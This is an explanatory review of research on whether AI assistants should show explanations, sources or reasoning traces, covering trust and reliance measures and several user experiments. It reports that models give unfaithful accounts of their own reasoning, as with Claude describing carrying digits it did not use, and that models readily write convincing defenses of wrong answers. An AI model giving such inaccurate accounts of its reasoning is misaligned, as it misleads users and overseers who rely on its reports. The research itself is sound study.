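# Whether AI assistants should show their reasons and sources

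## What an assistant can show with an answer, and how trust is measured

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text a word or part of a word at a time. The company behind the assistant decides whether to show users the answer alone or to add reasons, links to web pages, or some of the text that the model wrote before answering. These additions, called *justifications* here, may help users judge whether the answer is right, or may just make it look better. Users need to judge answers because current assistants still make errors, and a wrong output can come with a coherent but misleading justification, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

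### One question answered five ways

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. The answer is yes, since Paris has now hosted three times and Tokyo twice. An assistant could give this answer in five ways.

A *bare answer* gives only the conclusion, such as "Yes". It takes a second to read and gives the user nothing to examine. Anyone who doubts it has to check elsewhere or judge it by how the assistant has done on similar questions.

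An *explanation* is text that gives reasons why the answer is correct, such as that Paris held the Games in 1900, 1924 and 2024, and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021. A user who remembers some of these dates can use them to check the answer. But an explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. A model whose training data ended before the summer of 2024 might reply that each city has held the Games twice and list four accurate dates, with no sign that a fifth is missing.

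A *citation* is a named or linked source attached to the answer or to one claim in it, such as a link to the International Olympic Committee's list of host cities. Its advantage is that the evidence lies outside the model. The user still has to open the page, find the relevant line and decide whether it supports the answer. The time and effort this takes is the *verification cost*. Checking the list of host cities might take half a minute, while checking a claim about a drug against a long trial report might take an hour, and the link may turn out to be irrelevant or dead.

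A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. If the question is whether Paris or Tokyo has hosted the Olympics more often, the trace might list each city's Games and count three for Paris and two for Tokyo. It might also explain that 1940 is left out because war prevented Tokyo from hosting that year as planned. The user can then see where the answer could have gone wrong. But a trace can take a long time to read. OpenAI tells developers that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single problem.

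A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace, shown in its place, such as "Counted each city's Games, leaving out the cancelled 1940 Games." It is quick to read, but the user can't tell what it left out. Current products often show users either a summary or no reasoning at all. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text its interface returns is always a summary.

A model's explanation may not describe how it got its answer, though people easily assume that it does. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as a description of why the answer is correct, which may have little to do with why the model produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network computed a rough value for the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined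 to give 95. When asked how it had reached the result, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method correctly justifies the answer, but it is a false account of what happened inside the model. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

Researchers call an explanation or trace *faithful* when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the text looks to a person. Neither property guarantees that the answer is right, since a model can give a faithful account of bad reasoning. Explanations can still be useful evidence about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they helped other models predict how the explaining model would behave. How much faithfulness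 matters depends on what the user wants to know. It hardly matters for the Olympics question, because the dates are right or wrong regardless of how the model produced them. A user who wants to know whether the assistant consulted a medical guideline needs a record of what it consulted.

Some early AI systems could show the reasoning behind their questions. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, worked from several hundred if-then rules, and a physician could respond to its questions with the command WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it prints the rule it is applying, under which a "no", combined with three facts already established about the organism, would be strong evidence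 (0.8 on the program's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. A second command, HOW, showed where each fact came from. Because the replies came directly from the rules in use and a log of the session, they were guaranteed to match the program's actual reasoning.

Commercial expert systems, as such rule-based programs became known, adopted the scheme in the 1980s. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the MYCIN project, cites a survey in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the features a consultation program might offer. According to the retrospective, MYCIN could print its rule but contained no information about why the rule was sound, which made the printout least useful to students, who had the most to learn from it. A language model, by contrast, can produce reasons on any subject, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation behind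 its answer.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for how justifications affect users comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is what the person then does. They described failures caused by too much trust and by too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See's first recommendation was therefore to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Trust should match what the system can do, which they called calibration. It should also rise and fall as the system's ability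 changes from one situation to another, which they called resolution.

Relying on an assistant usually means adopting its answer, which researchers can count. They usually measure trust by asking people about it. A widely used questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 items. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who had observed trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Their answers fell into two factors, trust and distrust, whereas a single score places people on one scale from low to high.

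Studies have often confused trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that set out to measure trust in explained AI decisions. One measured the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine, and found that explanations raised it. The other used a survey scale and found no effect. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things, and neither measure can replace the other. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. Users may rely on a tool they distrust because they are busy, or ignore one they rate highly because they are confident in their own judgement.

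### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Counting acceptances is still not enough, because accepting an answer is good or bad depending on whether the answer is right. Three quantities separate the cases:

- appropriate acceptance, P(accept | right): the share of right answers that the user accepts. What is missing from 100% is *underreliance*, the rejection of right answers.
- *overreliance*, P(accept | wrong): the share of wrong answers that the user accepts.
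- *discrimination*, P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong): how much more readily the user accepts right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 answers, and two users go through all of them.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Appropriate acceptance | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Overreliance | 0.80 | 0.20 |
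| Discrimination | 0.15 | 0.60 |

User A accepts 92 answers and user B accepts 68. A's behaviour shows more trust, and A would very likely score higher on a trust questionnaire too. But A accepts four out of every five wrong answers, while B accepts one in five. If A and B had seen different versions of the same assistant, a company that tracked only trust or acceptance would have picked A's version. A user who accepted everything would score even higher on those measures but have a discrimination of zero, the same as one who tossed a coin over each answer.

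The two users make the same number of mistakes, but A accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, while B accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Which user does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right answer only means spending a minute looking it up, and acting on a wrong one means taking the wrong dose of a medicine, B does far better. For pub-quiz questions, A's habits may be sensible. Discrimination alone does not show which user does better, so a study should also report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

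Published figures for overreliance are hard to compare because studies define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used definitions like those above, and ten others took account of what the user believed beforehand. In the second group, people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. The researchers count how often someone who was wrong switches to correct advice, and how often someone who was right resists bad advice. They exclude cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. This is stricter and in one way fairer, because the simple definition counts a user as overreliant if they were wrong from the start and stayed wrong after seeing wrong advice, even though the advice changed nothing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with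 AI help, also counts overreliance only where people started out right, so its figure of 1.7% can't sensibly be compared with user A's 80%.

A more basic objection is that these definitions judge the user by luck. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu take it from Fok and Weld in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999% of the time, someone who is unsure and accepts the AI's answer has acted sensibly, even if that answer is wrong. Scoring by outcome counts this as overreliance. The objection is sound for single decisions and for near-perfect systems. It is much weaker when one answer in five is wrong and checking is easy, and comparing rates over many answers can still show whether one display helps people more than another. The paper also points out that an output can be partly right. An answer with nine good claims and one bad one does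 not fit an accept-or-reject table.

Some experiments therefore ask users for a probability that the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, score such judgements in two ways. *Calibration* is the match between how confident users are and how often the answers are right, and its usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts all N judgements into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of judgements n_b in it:

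ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Zero is perfect. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), measures discrimination. It is the probability that the user had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the user's confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means the user had more confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one. In the example, the assistant's 80 right and 20 wrong answers form 1,600 right-wrong pairs to compare.

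A user's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. A third user who writes "80%" beside all 100 answers has an ECE of zero, since 80% of them are right, but an AUC of only 0.5. This user knows roughly how often the assistant is right but cannot tell which answers are wrong. A fourth user, who writes 60% beside every right answer and 50% beside every wrong one, separates them perfectly and has an AUC of 1, but has a poor ECE of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42.

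AUC also allows a rough comparison with experiments that record only acceptance. If "accept" counts as high confidence and "reject" as low, AUC equals one half plus half the discrimination, which gives 0.575 for user A and 0.80 for user B. A standing notice that the assistant makes mistakes could lower everyone's confidence a little, which would improve ECE among overconfident users but leave AUC unchanged.

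## Bare answers compared with explained and sourced answers

After observing their 16 ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which they controlled what came with each answer. They recorded how people responded to bare, explained and sourced answers, both right and wrong. From these results, we can estimate how accurate an assistant has to be before explanations help its users more than they harm them.

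### An experiment with four kinds of answer

The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, answered factual questions with help from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype assistant. Each question had two possible answers. One asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (they don't), and another whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the trench). To find questions that people would need help with, the researchers wrote 32 from two books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. Random guessing would get half of them right, so intuition tends to mislead people on these questions.

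Theta was fictional, and the researchers used ChatGPT to create its answers. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. They deleted the explanations to make the bare answers. For sources, they gave the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and attached three of the links it returned, which were real and mostly accurate. In the resulting 2×2×2 design, each answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. Every participant saw one answer of each of the eight types, so the experiment compares the same people's responses across types. Participants knew that Theta could make mistakes, but not that half its answers were wrong, and they got no feedback. They could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves. The researchers preregistered the experiment,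 meaning they filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Confidence, answer right | Confidence, answer wrong | Wanted follow-up, answer right | Wanted follow-up, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bare answer) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 | 28.2% | 27.6% |
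| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Confidence is how sure participants were of the answer they submitted, on a scale from 1 to 7. The follow-up columns show the share of participants who wrote another question they would like to ask Theta.

People agreed with wrong bare answers more often than with right ones. This resulted from how the researchers chose the questions and should not be expected elsewhere. The differences between the rows matter more. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Taken at face value, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap in agreement (right minus wrong) went from −11.0 points to −4.6. But Kim and colleagues do not report a statistically significant difference between the two increases,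 so it is safer to conclude only that explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

Sources had a different effect, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, a significant contrast (p = 0.002). Discrimination, which is agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones, rose from −11.0 points to +5.2. When the sources came with an explanation, agreement with wrong answers rose back to 76.9%, nearly the level for bare answers.

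Explanations and sources affected participants' confidence more than whether the answer was right. Participants were more confident in what they submitted after seeing a wrong answer with an explanation and sources (5.61) than after seeing a right answer with neither (4.55). Explanations also reduced how often participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, from about 70% to 28%, with a similar drop for right and wrong answers. This could matter in ordinary use, where a user might discover an error by asking again. With sources alone, participants wanted to ask more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

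Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may be because more careful people chose to click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on a question. They still got the question wrong in 63% of the cases where Theta did, although the pages they opened were usually accurate and relevant.

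Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which a reader could notice without checking another source. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and 73.2% when there was no explanation. A bad explanation can therefore give users a warning that a bare answer can't, but the warning is weak, since participants still agreed with most of these answers. The contradictions were also not assigned at random, so something else about the three questions where they occurred may account for part of the drop.

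### How accurate an assistant must be for explanations to pay

Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which is far worse than current assistants do on most factual questions. The results can still be used to estimate what would happen with a better assistant. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. Then

user accuracy = p × (user accuracy on right answers) + (1 − p) × (user accuracy on wrong answers)

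User accuracy on right answers is the rate at which users agreed with them. Each question had only two options, so a user who rejected a wrong answer got the question right, and user accuracy on wrong answers is 100% minus the agreement rate. Accuracy on wrong answers was therefore 21.8% for bare answers, 17.2% with an explanation, 31.8% with sources and 23.1% with both.

Adding an explanation to a bare answer gains 11.0 points when the answer is right and loses 4.6 when it is wrong. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the explanation helps on average when 11.0p > 4.6(1 − p), or when p is above 4.6/15.6 (about 0.30). Adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources gains less (6.5 points) and loses more (8.7), so it helps only when p is above 8.7/15.2 (about 0.57). An explanation alone does better than sources alone when p is above about 0.75. Showing both an explanation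 and sources is better than a bare answer or an explanation alone at every value of p, because it did better than either on both right and wrong answers.

For an assistant that is right nine times in ten, the formula gives these results per 100 answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers rejected, of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bare answer) | 29.5 | 7.8 | 62.7% |
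| Explanation | 19.6 | 8.3 | 72.1% |
| Sources | 23.9 | 6.8 | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 18.1 | 7.7 | 74.2% |

If a company removes explanations to reduce overreliance, accepted errors fall from 8.3 to 7.8 per 100 answers, but users reject about ten more right answers and their overall accuracy drops by more than nine points. A company that measured only accepted errors would count the change as a success. When answers also have sources, removing the explanations lowers accepted errors from 7.7 to 6.8, and accuracy drops by less, from 74.2% to 69.2%.

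Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm. At p = 0.9, if bare answers replace explained ones, people accept 0.46 fewer wrong answers and reject 9.9 more right ones per 100 answers, so the change is worthwhile only if k is above about 21. If answers already have both explanations and sources, dropping the explanations is worthwhile if k is above about 7.

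A user who accepted everything from this assistant would be right 90% of the time, far more often than users were with any of the four formats. On these figures, accepting everything gives the highest accuracy once the assistant's own accuracy, p, is above about 0.54. When people know little about a subject and the assistant is fairly accurate, most of their mistakes come from rejecting right answers. Explanations then improve accuracy mainly by making people agree with the assistant more often, which can happen even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

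All this assumes that people would treat each answer the same way however often the assistant was right, which is doubtful. Someone who uses a reliable assistant every day will come to trust it, and may accept nearly every right answer with or without reasons and sources. The earlier sessions with ChatGPT show signs of this, though they covered more ordinary subjects and the assistant explained its answers by default. The 16 participants ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 right first answers, and with 9 of its 13 wrong ones. When acceptance of right answers is already that high, explanations can't raise it much. If they raised it by only 2 points, and still raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6, the break-even point would move from 0.30 to 0.70.

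The choice of questions matters for the same reason. The right answers in the large experiment tended to sound wrong, so people rejected a third of them when they came without explanations, and explanations had more room than usual to help. The researchers also told ChatGPT to write the wrong explanations in defense of answers they had picked. Mistakes a model makes unprompted could be easier or harder to notice. Each agreement rate in the first table rests on 308 responses, so the 4.6-point difference has a standard error of roughly 3 points, and the true break-even point for adding explanations to bare answers could lie anywhere from zero to about one half.

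### Predictions with and without reasons

Explanations could help in that experiment partly because they contained facts that participants did not have, such as population figures. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that mostly added no such facts. Half of their 320 participants judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual, such as study time or occupation, and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The predictions were right about two thirds of the time for students and about three quarters of the time for incomes.

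One group for each task saw the prediction alone. Each of the other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers got the extreme version by asking GPT-4o for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In one case it predicted that a student would pass and called any other view "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the judgement was correct.

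People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). The increase for the persuasive version fell just short of statistical significance, and people relied less on the prediction with the extreme version, perhaps because they found it unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four formats (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted in their preregistration that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive.

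They also found no evidence that explanations changed calibration. They use "calibration" to mean how steeply people's accuracy rises with their confidence, which is closer to discrimination than to the expected calibration error described earlier. So the result suggests that explanations did little to change people's ability to tell which of their own decisions were right.

People could follow a mostly correct predictor more often without a detectable gain in accuracy, because the expected gain is small. If agreement rose by five points on right and wrong predictions alike, and 70% of predictions were right, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. With only 80 people per format, the experiment could easily miss that. The gain would be smaller still if agreement rose more on wrong predictions than on right ones, and an exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests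 that it did. People who saw predictions alone followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations made people less discriminating, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Because the analysis was exploratory, it counts for less than the main results.

The agreement rates from the Theta experiment imply a better result than the one found with GPT-4o. With an assistant that is right 70% of the time, explanations should add about 6 points of accuracy (0.7 × 11.0 − 0.3 × 4.6). The difference is most likely due to what the explanations contained. Theta's gave people new facts to weigh, while GPT-4o's largely repeated and interpreted the table that people already had in front of them. The break-even point of 0.30 therefore can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

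### Earlier experiments with classifiers

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers in a field called explainable AI were studying whether explanations help. Their experiments mostly used classifiers, programs that sort things into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews. The explanation was usually a set of highlighted words or a list of the inputs that most influenced the output.

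*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in many of the early studies where explanations helped. In the studies it reviewed, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy. In one study, participants trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

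Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and had about 100 in each condition after screening. In two tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which for the logic questions and some of the reviews came from a person instead of the AI.

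Help from the AI raised people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. When highlights were added to explain the AI's recommendation, accuracy was 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either, and explanations written by people did no better. For beer reviews and logic questions, this was because explanations of the AI's choice tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

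For book reviews, however, explaining the recommendation improved performance by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. People working alone would not have made most of those mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw such clear mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried adapting explanations to the AI's confidence, giving reasons for the top two options when its confidence was low and for one option otherwise. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations but were not significantly more accurate, since someone who distrusts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

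These experiments compared an explanation plus a confidence score with a confidence score alone. That is a harder test for explanations than a comparison with a bare answer, and chat assistants do not usually show a score. But *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reported a similar result from a simpler experiment, in which some people had no AI help, some saw predictions, and some saw predictions with explanations. It reported that the predictions tended to help and the explanations added nothing further.

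Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, can show whether these cases are typical. They express each effect as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people with explained AI advice outperformed people with no help by 0.59. They outperformed people with unexplained AI advice by only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. A researcher who had only the first comparison might credit the explanations with a benefit that came from the advice.

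That second estimate rests on 11 comparisons and 999 observations, and the results varied a good deal. Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a particular explanation might help or harm substantially. A larger meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 articles and 7,706 people for the same comparison and also finds a small extra gain from explanations. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average may be too high.

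*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people who had AI help with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Across 106 experiments, people with AI help did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. They did worse by 0.25 when the AI explained its answer and by 0.21 when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered far more. People with AI help did worse by 0.54 when the AI was better and better by 0.46 when the person was.

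Two tasks from one study illustrate this. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI's advice. That fits what happened with Theta, whose users knew so little about the questions that accepting everything would soon have been their best policy.

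Explanations can help in some tasks even if their average effect is close to zero. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that radiologists with explained AI identified lung lesions more precisely than radiologists with unexplained AI, meaning that a smaller share of the lesions they reported were false alarms. Precision was not one of the study's main measures, so this result needs repeating. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers one possible reason the findings differ. It reanalyses two earlier experiments to see how much useful information the explanations added to what people already had. In one, on judging the sentiment of texts, they added hardly any and barely helped. In the other, on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. Some of the disappointing results with classifiers may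 be due to weak explanations, since highlighting words in a review that someone has just read explains little.

### What carries over to current models

Language models can write explanations that contain facts and arguments, so they might do better than highlighted words. Some recent evidence suggests they do. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The 2024 analysis had found almost no difference: people with AI help were ahead of people alone by 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

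This is a reason not to assume that results from classifiers apply unchanged, but it is far from showing that explanations now work. The papers that included explanations may also have used different tasks, models or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a lead for future experiments. A larger gain over working alone is also weak evidence that people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, since they can get that gain just by agreeing more with a model that is usually right. On average, people using generative AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

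Explanations make people more willing to accept an answer, including a wrong one. This is the finding most likely to hold for current models. Studies have found the effect with highlighted words, factual paragraphs and commentary on a table, though not in every task. Its size is much less certain. The explanations in both language-model experiments came from GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. When Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the tone and persuasiveness of the text varied between prompts in a way broadly similar to GPT-4o's. They expect that people would also respond similarly, but they did not test this.

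More accurate models also make overall accuracy a less useful measure. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, raising acceptance of its wrong answers by 4.6 points lowers users' overall accuracy by less than a twentieth of a point. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would miss that effect, even if the rare errors did serious harm. Those errors may also be hard to notice. Bansal's book reviewers could resist an AI whose mistakes were obvious, but a better model will probably make fewer obvious mistakes. The questions put to Theta's users may be a better guide to the remaining errors than to everyday use, because the wrong answers sounded right.

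## Why explanations persuade, and when they help people catch errors

A wrong answer that already sounds right is even harder to reject when a fluent explanation comes with it. How far the explanation ought to change a reader's mind depends on how often the assistant would write an equally good one for a wrong answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact amount:

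odds after reading = odds before × P(explanation | right) / P(explanation | wrong)

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that an answer is right only from 80% to about 81%. A reader who becomes 95% sure after reading one is much more confident than the explanation justifies.

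Now suppose the reader checks the explanation, and 95% of explanations for right answers pass the check but only 20% of those for wrong answers do. If the explanation passes, the reader can be 95% confident in the answer. If it fails, the reader's confidence should drop to 20%. Both readers could see the same text, but it informs the one who checks because explanations for right answers pass more often.

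Without a check, language models come close to the first case because they can generate arguments for almost anything. ChatGPT, for example, wrote a defense of every one of Theta's wrong answers.

### Confidence without information

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of their 301 participants read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. The researchers also recorded each model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, but did not show it to participants. They chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

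The models' confidence, measured by their internal probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5, so little of the information in those probabilities reached them. They were also worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions.

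In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version was only the opening statement, about nine words long. People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, so the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers attached "sure" and "not sure" to answers regardless of the model's real confidence.

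Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed these judgements, keeping only those where the stated certainty happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, people's calibration and discrimination moved closer to the model's. No participant had used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the result is a forecast of the effect such an assistant might have.

Even then, participants' answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As with Bansal's participants, knowing which answers to doubt did not help them choose better ones.

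All three models are now old. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used responses from GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. In the study, 24 professionals judged 15 responses to questions from a critical thinking test, such as whether an argument depends on a particular assumption. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning as it was. The table gives their statistical model's estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

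| | Short response | Medium response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong response: people caught the error | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Correct response: people accepted it | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Discrimination was 35 points for medium responses, 10 for long ones and −4 for short ones. This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The intervals are wide, and those for medium and long responses overlap. The researchers also sorted GPT-5's responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length instead of assigning lengths at random. With seven wrong responses spread over three groups, a single unusually easy or hard question could produce much of the difference.

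The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between lengths. These errors should have been easy to catch because the conclusion contradicted the preceding reasoning, and some participants did notice what one called "a switch at the end". But people reading for the general drift can miss even visible errors, and participants missed nearly half of these with medium-length responses.

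### Empty and deceptive reasons

If longer text can raise confidence without informing people, an empty reason might too. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested empty reasons on people about to use a photocopier, in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked to go first, giving no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed with no reason, 94% with the real one and 93% with the empty one. With twenty pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% with the real one. So the empty reason worked only when the request was small. In a partial replication published in 1985, Folkes found that agreement depended on what the reason was, which suggests that people were listening more closely than Langer had supposed.

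Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), a laboratory study of 30 people using a prototype that recommended meals. People trusted the prototype about as much when its explanations were empty as when they were real. With about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of this test in *Quality Without Usefulness*, though with language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 looked at a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They always saw the data behind the forecast, sometimes with a written explanation of how the program had reached it and sometimes with an explanation written for a different week.

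| Text shown with the forecast | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Account of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Account of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

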